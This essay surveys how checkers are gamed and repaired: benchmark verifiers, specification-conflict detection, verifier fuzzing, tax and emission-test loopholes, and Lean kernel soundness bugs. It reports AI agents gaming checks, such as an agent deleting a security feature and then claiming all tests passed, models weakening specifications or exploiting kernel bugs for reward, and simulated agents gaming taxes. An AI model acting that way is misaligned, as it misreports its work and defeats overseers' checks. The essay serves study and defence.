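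Official verifiers released with benchmarks more often accept bad work. Part of the reason may be how developers repair them. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Most of the tasks were thrown out, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of the 500 had tests that accepted wrong solutions. Developers have a reason to complain when their correct solutions fail, but usually not when their wrong ones pass.

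During training, a verifier that wrongly rejects unusual solutions makes an agent less likely to try them, but the agent can learn to give wrong answers only if the verifier accepts them.

### When the writer is also the agent

The models in these experiments had nothing to gain from a weak check, but some AI systems do. Yin and colleagues point to training systems in which one AI system writes both the tasks and the verifiers that supply its own rewards. If its reward rises with its pass rate, it can earn more by solving the tasks or by setting weaker requirements, which is usually easier. The proof checker in the sorting example can't prevent this, because it tests a program against whatever specification it receives. An operator would have to audit whether the specification had changed.

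The same conflict can arise when the writer and the agent are separate but share an interest, or when a company describes its own product's intended purpose under the EU AI Act.

Neither Yin and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues gave a writer a stake in the result, so their experiments can't show how often an AI system would deliberately weaken a specification. They do show that a writer testing its own work tends to unintentionally repeat its mistakes in the test.

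Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers to find out why their writers had missed the faults. In eight cases, the writer had tested the verifier only on solutions that fitted its own mistaken assumption. One verifier for a software repair wrongly prohibited changes to certain files, but every trial solution left those files unchanged, so more trials of the same kind would not have exposed the error. In the other eight cases, the writer submitted the verifier without ever seeing it pass a correct solution.

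The obvious remedy is to have the requirement stated twice, independently, and compare the results. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, do this for coding tasks that come with a written description and a set of tests. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification of what the program should do. If it could see the tests, it might copy their errors. A second agent translates the tests into formal requirements without judging them, and a third matches the two. Lean, a proof checker, then tries to confirm that

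no program *f* satisfies both Spec(*f*) and Test(*f*).

A confirmed proof means that an honest agent can't pass the tests. Agents given such tasks often cheat instead of reporting the contradiction. In one case, a task asked for a security feature that reset a user's session, but a corrupted test penalized that feature. The agent deleted the feature and reported that all tests passed.

Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks and ran SpecGuard on them. They also asked an AI judge whether each task contradicted itself.

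| | SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol | AI judge with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Could not decide | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on the original tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantage is that it rarely cleared a broken task and backed most of its findings with a proof, producing one for 51.1% of the corrupted tasks. With another model, Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an operator who also held back every undecided task would catch about 92% of the conflicts but delay about 24% of the sound tasks.

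A valid proof can still rest on a bad translation. The researchers read 60 of the proved cases and judged that 52 represented the task faithfully, 2 did so weakly and 6 did not. The same model played all three roles in each run, so separating the roles might not reveal that it had misunderstood a phrase in the description. Of 22 contradictions that arose naturally in public software projects, SpecGuard found 9, missed 1 and could not decide on 12.

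### Looking for blind spots before agents do

A writer who controls the checker can attack it before anyone else does. Software testers call one way of doing this fuzzing: they feed a program large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs and look for wrong responses. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to the verifiers that AI developers use in training:

1. Take some tasks with known answers, and generate faulty responses of many kinds, such as two contradictory answers or code that prints the expected output without computing it.
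2. Run each response through the verifier and through a stricter reference version.
3. Inspect every response that the verifier accepts and the reference rejects.
4. Add a check for each kind of fault, and repeat with new responses.

Ray planted bugs in three small verifiers to see what the method would find. A math verifier that accepted the first number in a response passed 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%. A check for contradictory answers made no difference, but a tighter limit on rounding brought the rate to zero. Similar repairs cut false acceptances from 87% to zero in a verifier for tool calls and from 55% to zero in one for code.

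Those zeros apply only to the faults Ray thought to generate, and the reference version was built with the same faults in mind. The order of the repairs is more useful because it shows a developer which ones matter. Ray also tested Math-Verify, an existing open-source tool, which accepted 10 of 60 responses that the reference counted as wrong. A stricter tool accepted none of them and still passed all 40 correct responses, but it could not read 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for Math-Verify. That could cause false rejections when answers come in more varied formats.

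Later work has found blind spots that nobody planted. Before building their benchmark, Yin and colleagues tested the official verifiers of 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of defects. In 35 of those 45, the software counted skipped tests as passed. Zhang and colleagues damaged correct solutions to see whether official verifiers would reject them. On DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, 36 of 106 verifiers gave full marks to an otherwise correct solution with one block of changes removed. On τ²-bench, 33 of 146 accepted at least some attempts with a missing step or a slightly wrong value.

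The researchers also had an AI agent read the source code of 82 verifiers from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam and look for weaknesses. One verifier compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned them all to "unknown customer". The agent reported 723 suspected faults, and 158 remained after a second AI agent tried to refute them. The researchers tested 70 of these on the real verifiers, confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Most of the others were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks either. An AI search like this takes little effort, but a writer still has to run a suspected exploit to know whether it works.

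Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme (2022) proposed something similar for tax law in *Shelter Check*. A legislature or tax authority would give an AI system a draft law and the existing law, and have it search for ways to reduce tax that the drafters did not intend. The drafters could then close a loophole before anyone used it. A mixing bowl, for example, combines two ordinary partnership steps. A program could try far more such combinations than a committee could. With 20 kinds of step, there are 64 million possible sequences of six.

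Holzenberger later worked with Peter Fratrič and David Restrepo Amariles on a prototype, described in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), that combines a plain-language interface with a formal language for planning. The researchers used it to expose avoidance schemes in a case study. This is much narrower than searching a whole tax code, where a translation error could hide a real loophole or produce a false one.

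Tax law also lacks the reference version that fuzzing depends on. Ray could count a response as wrong because each task had a known answer. A program can calculate that a series of transactions lowers someone's tax, but Congress often lowers taxes on purpose, and partners often move property for good business reasons. Someone has to decide which results the law was meant to produce, and legislators who voted for the same bill may disagree. A public version of the tool would also let tax advisers run the same search.

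## Who adapts faster, the rule writer or the agent?

A legislature and a tax adviser who run the same search will find many of the same loopholes. The adviser can recommend one to a client the next day, while the legislature has to pass a law to close it. The economist Edward Kane built a theory of regulation around this difference in speed.

### Kane's regulatory dialectic

Kane took the structure of his theory from Hegel. Regulation is the thesis, avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and re-regulation is the synthesis, which becomes the thesis of the next round. Kane wrote in *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation* (2011) that avoidance starts immediately, but re-regulation comes "after a long delay", often under pressure from a crisis.

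Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, used the idea to explain how American banks and savings institutions changed in the 1960s and 1970s. He proposed that their managers adapted more efficiently, on average, than the managers of the several competing agencies that regulated them. When technology and markets change quickly and at an unpredictable pace, the firms respond sooner than the agencies. A plausible reason is that a bank can try a new product and see whether it makes money, while an agency has to understand the product, decide whether it is a problem and get other authorities to agree.

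For example, US law banned interest on checking accounts, but in 1972 savings banks in Massachusetts began to offer savings accounts that paid interest and let customers withdraw money with orders that worked like checks. Congress did not allow such accounts nationwide until 1980.

Kane's later examples come from the Basel accords, international agreements on how much capital banks must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the first accord, in 1988, a bank generally needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to companies. Banks moved risky loans into separate entities that the calculation left out, much as British firms had used orphan subsidiaries to hide debt, but the banks could still lose money if the loans went bad. Regulators agreed on a second accord in 2004 and, after the financial crisis, a third in 2010.

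Kane attributes the delay both to slow officials and to banks, which negotiate the rules with governments and lobby against stricter ones. Agents can therefore slow the rule writer down as well as adapt faster than it does.

This history fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Kane proposed the difference in speed to explain what had happened to American banking, so the same events can't also confirm it. Schemes that regulators stop within weeks also leave less of a record than schemes that last for years. And some repairs are quick. The US Treasury issued the rule that ended the merger of Pfizer and Allergan less than five months after the companies announced it. It could do this without a vote in Congress, whereas a Basel accord needs the agreement of many countries.

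### How many gaps are open at once

A simple model shows why both speeds matter. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose agents find four usable gaps a year, and the rule writer takes 18 months to close each one. On average, six gaps are open at any time. In general,

*N* = λ*W*,

where *N* is the average number of open gaps, λ is the number that agents find each year, and *W* is how many years each one stays open. Mathematicians who study queues call this Little's law. It describes long-run averages, and it holds whether the discoveries arrive steadily or in bursts.

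Suppose agents search ten times as fast, perhaps because AI does the searching. If repairs still take 18 months, the average rises to 40 × 1.5, or 60 open gaps. To get back to six, the rule writer would have to close each gap in about eight weeks.

Repairs can also create gaps, as when the Treasury's rule on inversions set a new three-year cutoff. If each repair creates an average of *r* new gaps, where *r* is less than 1, the yearly number of discoveries rises from λ to λ / (1 − *r*). If *r* is one-half, discoveries rise from four a year to eight, and the number of gaps open at once rises from six to twelve.

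If the checker never changes, any gap that the rule writer can't close by rewording the rule stays open permanently. Four such gaps a year would add up to 40 after ten years. The total presumably stops growing once agents run out of gaps worth finding. The total also doesn't measure how large the gaps are, since one gap that every taxpayer uses can cost more than 60 that hardly anyone uses.

### European cars under one test

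Regulators rarely measure what a fixed checker misses over many years, but such a record exists for the European fuel-use test. A laboratory test on rollers gives each new car model an official figure for carbon dioxide (CO₂). The figure also reflects fuel use, since nearly all the carbon in the fuel turns into CO₂. Until 2017 the test followed the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. In 2009 the European Union set binding targets for manufacturers' average official emissions, with penalties for missing them.

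Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the official figures with records of how much fuel about 1.3 million cars really used. Tietge works at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, and the records came from drivers, company fleets and car magazines in eight countries. The researchers defined the gap as

(real emissions − official emissions) / official emissions.

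The gap between official and real emissions rose from about 8% for new cars in 2001 to 39% in 2017. Official emissions fell by 30% over those years. An estimate based on German drivers' records suggests that real emissions fell by only about 10%.

Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the growth to manufacturers who tuned their cars and their procedures to the test. Changes in how people drive don't explain it. For example, laboratories set their rollers to imitate the resistance a car meets on the road, using values the manufacturers supplied. Independent organizations measured higher resistance. Tietge and colleagues cite estimates that the manufacturers' values account for more than a third of the gap, and that other tolerances in the laboratory test account for more than half. Manufacturers weren't at fault for all the causes. Laboratories test cars with the air conditioning off, and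 over the period almost every new car came to have it.

The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, because its engineers could then apply what they had learned about the test. It also grew faster after about 2007, as the binding targets approached and then took effect. A manufacturer that reported realistic figures would have had to spend more than its rivals to reach the same target.

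After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Tietge and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may have used up most of the old test's loopholes, as one would expect if a fixed checker has a limited number of them. But manufacturers had also met the 2015 target two years early, so they were under less pressure, and they may have held back new models until the new test arrived. Sales of diesel cars, which have larger gaps, were also falling. The data don't show how much each factor contributed.

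### What happened after the new test arrived

In September 2017, five years after ICCT researchers began publishing evidence of the growing gap, the EU began to replace the old test with one closer to ordinary driving. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) follows the change in a German database where drivers record their fuel use. Its figures differ a little from the earlier ones, which combined many sources. In the German data, the gap under the old test rose from 4% in 2001 to about 37% in 2016. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was 30% under the old test and 8% under the new one.

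The gap under the new test then grew to about 12% for cars registered in 2023, and seems to have leveled off in 2024. The Government of the Netherlands' *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025) reports a similar trend in fuel-card data, with the gap for gasoline and diesel cars growing again from 2022. The gap has grown more slowly under the new test, by four percentage points in five years compared with 33 points in fifteen years under the old one, but the old gap also grew slowly at first, so it is too early to say that the new test is holding up better.

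The gap is much larger for plug-in hybrids, which run on either a charged battery or an engine. Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry meters that record their fuel use. In the meter data, ordinary cars, including other hybrids, emitted 18% more than their official figures if registered in 2021 and 19% more if registered in 2023. For plug-in hybrids, the excess rose from 265% to 401%, so those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure.

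The main reason is an assumption in the test about how much of their driving people do on battery power. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometer on gasoline and nothing on its battery. If the formula assumes that the owner covers 80% of the distance on the battery, the official figure is 30 grams. If the owner rarely charges the car and covers only 20% of the distance on the battery, it actually emits 120 grams. A manufacturer can benefit from this mistake without manipulating the test, because selling more plug-in hybrids lowers its official average.

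The EU adjusted the formula in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. But according to newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026), a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposes suspending future corrections. The regulators know about this gap, have data from millions of cars and have worked out how to shrink it, but they may lose the authority to do so.

### A new school test

American schools provide a shorter example of a familiar check being replaced. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third graders in a large, poor urban district that had switched from one standardized test to another. Average mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year after the switch, then recovered within a few years. When the researchers then gave some of the students the old test, those students did much worse than earlier students had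 done when the district still used it.

If scores had risen because students understood mathematics better, they should have done well on both tests. More likely, teachers had learned what the new test covered and stopped preparing students for the old one. Scores recovered faster than the gap in car emissions grew, perhaps because a teacher can change a lesson in a week, while a manufacturer may wait years to redesign a car.

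Koretz and colleagues studied only one district and named neither it nor the tests. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critic of this research objects to that secrecy and considers the evidence for inflated scores thin. The secrecy does make the result harder for others to check, but it doesn't explain why scores fell on whichever test the schools weren't using.

### Taxpayers and a tax planner that both learn

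Researchers can't rerun the history of European car testing with a quicker regulator, but in a simulation they can control when each side starts learning. Salesforce and Harvard researchers did this with taxes in work that appeared between 2020 and 2022. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small simulated world in which four AI agents with different skill levels collect wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for money. Without being told to, the less skilled agents learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled one learned to buy materials and build.

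Each run of the simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of a year, another AI system, the planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and shares it equally among the agents. The agents want money after tax but dislike work. The planner tries to maximize

equality × productivity,

where productivity is total income, and equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. The planner can see what the agents own and trade, but not how skilled they are.

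Training both sides at once is hard because each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. If the planner sets wild tax rates early on, the agents may conclude that work never pays and stop learning. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents without taxes first. They then introduced taxes capped at 10% and gradually raised the cap to 100% while both the agents and the planner continued to learn. They also rewarded the planner for varying its choices so that it wouldn't settle on one schedule too soon.

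The agents learned to game the tax. The most skilled one alternated between years of high and low income, which lowered its total bill. This works when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 coins in tax each year, or 100 in total. If it earns all 200 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 50 + 10, or 60.

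The simulation taxes each year separately, much as the refund shop's program checks each refund separately. The planner could change the rates but couldn't move the brackets or average an agent's income over several years, so it was a rule writer with a fixed checker. It could still have made the trick useless by choosing rates that rise with income. In a second paper titled *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) saw no such gaming under a version of the US federal schedule, which has rates like these. But the planner scored better overall with a schedule that left room for some gaming.

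The planner also did better than the main alternative, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that derives tax rates from the spread of incomes and from how strongly people respond to tax. In the 2020 paper, the planner's score for equality times productivity was 16% higher. In the 2021 paper, the researchers tuned the Saez formula for its best performance, and the planner's advantage was 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. Since the agents gamed the Saez tax too, these comparisons don't show how much the gaming lowered the scores.

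These results also don't settle who adapts faster, because the researchers decided that themselves. They gave the agents a head start so that the planner would learn from realistic responses, then let the planner test its taxes over an enormous number of simulated years, far more practice than any legislature gets. The results do show that a rule writer can gain without stopping every trick, provided it learns how agents respond.

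The 2020 paper also tried one of the planner's schedules on people, who played a simplified version of the game for money. The schedule matched the Saez formula on equality times productivity and beat it on a measure that gives more weight to the poorest players. The players did things that the AI agents hadn't, such as blocking each other's access to wood and stone.

Later work simulated larger economies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a 2024 model by Mi and colleagues with 10,000 households, based on US data. Learned policies again did better than conventional ones, and households again learned to avoid tax. Rawat calls the original result "suggestive rather than decisive", partly because it depends on how one measures welfare and partly because the agents could respond only in ways that the simulation allowed. For example, they couldn't hire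 an accountant or set up a trust. The responses that cause the most trouble for a real tax planner may be ones that nobody thought to include in the simulation.

### What sets the speed on each side

The first influence on who adapts faster is the cost of searching for loopholes. Kane thinks this cost helps explain why the 2008 financial crisis was worst in rich countries. Banks there had many complicated instruments to choose from, low trading costs and lenient creditors, so avoiding the rules was cheap. As the costs fell and the loopholes became better known, banks in poorer countries could afford to do it too. Cheap AI search helps both sides, but it helps the agent more, because an agent can stop after finding one good gap while a rule writer has to keep looking for the others.

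Agents also gain from copying. Knowledge of the American earned income credit took more than a decade to spread from a few areas to much of the country. Promoters spread tax schemes faster because they earn a fee from each client. Tricks may spread among AI agents with no delay, because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and every copy starts with whatever tricks the model learned in training. Regulators can also copy each other's repairs, but each regulator usually has to go through its own legal procedure first.

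The rule writer can't fix a gap in the rule until it notices it, so better detection helps it make repairs sooner. ICCT (2017) compared car markets between 2001 and 2014 and found that the gap between official and real emissions grew fastest in the EU and more slowly in Japan and the United States. In a press release in Brave New Europe's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, Tietge credits independent American tests of cars already on the road. The countries also used different official tests, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The EU's fuel meters now give it better data than the old test did, but mechanics have had to download most of the readings during repairs and maintenance. By the time of the 2026 study, the data covered only 13% of the ordinary cars registered in 2023. New models approved from late November 2026 have to send their readings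 to the manufacturer wirelessly, which should cut the delay.

Finding a flaw in a checker does little good unless someone has the authority to correct it. The developers of a proof checker can quickly fix a bug they find, while one accounting standard took nine years to draft. Legislators can avoid some of this delay by agreeing on a response in advance. EU law asks the European Commission to work out a method for adjusting each manufacturer's emissions results or targets from 2030 if the gap between test results and real-world emissions keeps growing. The Commission then wouldn't need a new law each time manufacturers found another way to exploit the test.

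A fixed enforcement contract does the opposite. However soon someone finds a gap, the rule writer can respond only by changing the rules.

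## When does keeping the checker fixed make a system safer?

Promising never to change the checker can still be worthwhile. People can plan around a constant checker, outsiders can inspect it, repeated study can eventually uncover all its faults, and the agents it judges can't gradually change it in their favor.

### Planning and inspection

Lon Fuller made the best-known case for keeping rules constant in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Among other things, Rex keeps his rules secret, changes them so often that nobody can plan by them, and decides cases in ways that don't match the rules he announced. Fuller thought a government that failed badly enough in any of these ways would not be governing by law at all.

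The mismatch between Rex's rules and his decisions is a fault in the checker. If officials apply a rule unpredictably, someone who has read it still doesn't know what to do. But Fuller asked only that law not change too often, so his argument supports a stable checker more than a permanent one. He also wanted officials to interpret a rule according to its purpose, and a program that compares two numbers can't do that.

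Suppose a firm could spend $60,000 reorganizing its records to suit an audit and then save $20,000 a year in fees. The investment pays off only if the audit stays the same for more than three years. The same is true for a rival that could spend $60,000 finding a gap in the audit worth $20,000 a year. Promising not to change the audit encourages both firms to invest, so the promise's effect on safety depends partly on how many gaps there are to find.

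A public, fixed checker also helps outsiders, because a review of it stays valid and results from different years are comparable. But a fixed test can mislead while people are still preparing for it, as the European car test did. The American school district's old test was a useful check on its new one because teachers had stopped preparing students for the old one.

### Using up the faults

Suppose a new checker has 20 blind spots, and each year people find and repair half of those that remain. After three years, an average of 2.5 are left (20 × (½)³). Replacing the checker with a new one of the same initial quality would bring the number back to 20. An old program that many people have attacked may therefore be safer than a better-designed one that nobody has tested.

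Keeping the checker fixed makes a system safer only if somebody closes the loopholes that are found. Car makers may have already been exploiting most of the loopholes in the old European test by 2015, but those loopholes stayed open and the official figures stayed far too low.

Repairing a bug changes the checker's program but need not change what counts as a right answer. A company that corrects a multiplication error in its calculators hasn't changed arithmetic. A fixed enforcement contract should allow such repairs, or it will preserve the bugs along with the rules. This exception is easy to apply when everyone can recognize a bug, but harder when people disagree about what counts as one. For example, lawyers and company directors could argue for years over whether the narrow British definition of a subsidiary was a mistake.

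### Choosing which cases the checker sees

Marc Galanter's 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* explains how agents can steer a checker. It distinguishes one-shotters, who rarely go to court, from repeat players, who go often. Someone injured in a car crash is usually a one-shotter, and the insurer on the other side is a repeat player. The injured person mainly wants compensation, but the insurer also cares how a ruling would affect its later cases. It can therefore settle cases likely to set an unfavorable precedent and fight those likely to set a favorable one.

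Suppose an insurer faces 50 lawsuits over the same unclear clause. It settles the 40 it expects to lose, takes the other ten to court and wins eight. The published rulings favor the insurer by eight to two, although it would have lost most of the 50 cases. This can happen even if every judge was fair and every claimant who settled chose sensibly. Galanter calls his argument "speculations" in the article's subtitle, and he reasons from general features of the legal system rather than from a count of cases.

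The same thing could happen to any checker that learns from the cases it receives. Suppose the refund shop retrains its AI judge every month on human reviewers' decisions about doubtful refunds, and the refund agent chooses which cases the reviewers see. If the agent sends only cases where generosity is justified, the judge will learn to be generous. Keeping the judge fixed would prevent the agent from influencing it in this way.

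Freezing the checker doesn't remove the other advantages of repeat players. They know the existing rules better than their opponents do, and this knowledge is more useful the longer the rules last. They may also have lobbied over the checker's design, and a freeze would preserve any changes they won. Freezing is therefore most attractive when the checker already has almost no faults.

### A checker for mathematical proofs

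Proof assistants come closest to this. A mathematician or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules of logic. For example, the sum of any two even numbers is even because they can be written as 2*m* and 2*n*, and 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*). The kernel checks the rearrangement and the use of the definition of "even", regardless of who found the proof or how. Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean, now the most widely used proof assistant, in 2013. In the slides for a talk titled *Lean*, he tells users that they need to trust only the small kernel, not Lean's creator or the software that searches for proofs.

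A sound kernel accepts no invalid proof, however many an agent submits, so training could reinforce only valid proofs.

Mathematicians now rely on this. De Moura says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians value being able to work with people they have never met. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported in September that Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the equations of fluid flow with Levent Alpöge, had published three results with Lean-checked proofs. Buckmaster held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

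### What AI found in the kernels

A kernel is a program and can have bugs, and in 2026 people began using AI systems to find them. They used Anthropic's Claude to find seven in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. The most serious kind is a soundness bug, which lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. A single soundness bug can be enough to "prove" anything, because one false statement of the right kind implies every other statement.

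Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on July 22. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, anyone able to exploit the bug already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug also couldn't get a false proof past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources.

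The next bug was worse. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The "disproof" was a stunt. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used it to help launch a company whose product relies on Candle, a rival checker that he helped write. Reviewers who read the file, including Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat.

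Kiran Gopinathan reported the underlying bug on July 28, and the Lean developers pushed a fix one hour later, according to their account, which a user of the website Tildes excerpted (skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). The developers called the bug a mistake in the program, not a hole in Lean's logic. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, published the same day, warned that the bug could also fool comparator.

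The next main release included 12 changes to the kernel, counting the two July fixes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* describes five of them as fixes for soundness problems. Two of those problems affected people who used comparator without an additional independent kernel.

AI-assisted reviewers have also found faults outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes one that the security company found with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged the first fix about three hours after the report and finished the repair within five days. Anyone who listed the false proof's assumptions could spot the problem, because the list showed that the proof also relied on Lean's compiler.

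These repairs were far quicker than anything in tax law, but the repair times are measured from when somebody reported the bug. An AI agent that comes across a bug during training doesn't report it, so it can earn rewards for exploiting the bug until a person notices, however quickly the developers could fix it once they knew.

### Would a second kernel have caught it?

The false Collatz disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel. Nanoda didn't have the bug in Lean's kernel, but the old copy had an unrelated one, and Kumar's file exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the file. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report.

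An agent that looks for faults can get an invalid proof past several kernels if every kernel has a usable fault and one file can exploit them all. This differs from random error, where two kernels that each accepted 1 invalid proof in 1,000 would both accept only 1 in a million. If each kernel has a 20% chance of containing a usable fault and the faults are unrelated, there is a 4% chance that two kernels both have one and a 0.16% chance (0.2⁴) that four all do. Kernels that share a design are less independent. For example, a third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its programmers had copied that part of the design.

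Lean now comes with five kernels. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes two of them as verified, meaning their developers have mathematically proved them correct. In its strictest mode, comparator uses several kernels and requires all of them to accept a proof. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, plans to make such checks routine for ordinary users by February 2027. As de Moura points out, disagreement between kernels can also expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

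The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, shows how repeated study can help. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, some of them versions of the same kernel. The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted all 150 valid ones, while nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. The tests cover only kinds of fault that somebody has thought of, so a kernel with a perfect score could still have other faults. According to the site, results are really comparable only within one round of testing, because the kernels, the tests and Lean itself change between rounds.

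Mathematicians can probably tolerate an occasional bad kernel because they can quickly recheck all their old proofs after a repair. In the arena's speed tests, the official kernel took about 34 minutes of computing time to recheck mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest entry took about one minute. A tax authority can't reassess every past return that quickly after closing a loophole.

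Experts disagree about how long this will last. The post about Kumar's file announces a $256 bet between Max, a formal-methods researcher, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean programs. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that experienced Lean programmers find only after at least 48 hours of attention. Max expects to win because reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean. Max also points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company was looking for all the bugs it reported to Lean, or whether it discovered some because a model cheated in training.

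Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks a false proof would be hard to hide. Comparator exports each proof to a plain data file, which people can examine with many tools without running any of the agent's code. A trick that gets past one tool will probably look odd in another. This is a reason to expect people to detect false proofs, though not to prevent them, and detection may be good enough for a theorem.

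### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Max would also win if the statement were subtly wrong. The Lean manual explains that a kernel can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended. In January 2026, members of the Lean community examined a claimed formal solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Tomas Skrivan argued in the chat (Skrivan and Chow, 2026) that one condition in its definitions could never hold, and that nothing stopped a "solution" from covering an empty region of space. Lean could accept a proof built on such definitions even if the proof settled nothing about real fluids.

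Comparator deals with a narrower problem, in which the agent alters the statement it was asked to prove. A trusted party writes a file containing the statement. When the agent submits its proof, comparator checks that the statement and every definition it depends on match the trusted file exactly. Comparator would not detect an error in the trusted file itself, whether a person or an AI system had written it. The Lean FRO is also building a public registry of proved results that includes the exact statement and reviewers' comments, so that others can read what Lean checked.

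### Training against a proof checker

An agent in training has a strong reason to change what the checker is asked to prove. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs along with proofs that they meet a specification. An automatic verifier splits the specification into smaller claims and tries to prove each one, using hints from the model. A model can cheat by weakening the specification until it is trivially true, or by telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove.

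The researchers therefore froze the specification and put an audit above the verifier. The audit compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for commands that skip part of the proof. A submission's score is

*s* = Ω − *A* − 3*P* + 2*V*.

Ω is the weighted share of the required claims that the verifier could prove, from 0 to 1. *A* is 1 if the model altered the specification, and *P* is 1 if it assumed something it should have proved. *V* is 1 only if the verifier accepts the whole program and the audit finds neither fault. Otherwise, *A*, *P* and *V* are 0.

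| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Proves everything honestly | 2 to 3 |
| Proves part of it honestly | 0 to 1 |
| Passes by altering the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Never submits anything | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should have proved | −2 or less |

Suppose a program has two claims about its final result and one safety claim, and the two categories have weights of 1 and 0.5. If the model proves one of the result claims and the safety claim, its score is Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. A model that weakened the specification and proved everything in the easier version would score at most 0. The researchers also counted the required claims before the model started, so it couldn't raise its score by giving itself less to prove.

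Partial credit made training much more effective. On programs outside the training set, the largest model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of textbook-style tasks. When the reward was 1 for a complete, honest proof and 0 for anything else, the rate reached only 71.0%. On SWE-Proof, whose specifications describe changes to real software projects, success rose from 56.3% to 100%. The model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on tasks in a programming language and verifier it had never trained on, so it had learned more than how to satisfy one checker.

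Ma and colleagues selected the best version from each training run using the same held-out tasks on which they reported its results, which makes those results look somewhat better than they should. The all-or-nothing reward also required an honest proof, so comparing the two rewards doesn't show how much cheating the audit prevented.

A further experiment shows that an agent can get better at satisfying a specification without clearly getting better at the task the specification is meant to serve. The agent had to prove a small program that captured the required behavior and also repair the real project, which the researchers checked with hidden tests. With help from a second model trained to write proofs, its best rate of complete proofs was 88.1%, and its best rate of successful repairs was 72.5%, up from 59.6%. Without that help, its proof rate rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but its repair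 rate showed no clear trend.

### Proofs before actions

AI agents also send money and documents, and a test suite can't undo a payment. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose that an agent must prove that each action respects an agreed contract before it can act. A sealed environment called the Airlock holds whatever the contract protects, such as a passport or a deposit. It runs an action only after a small proof checker accepts the agent's proof.

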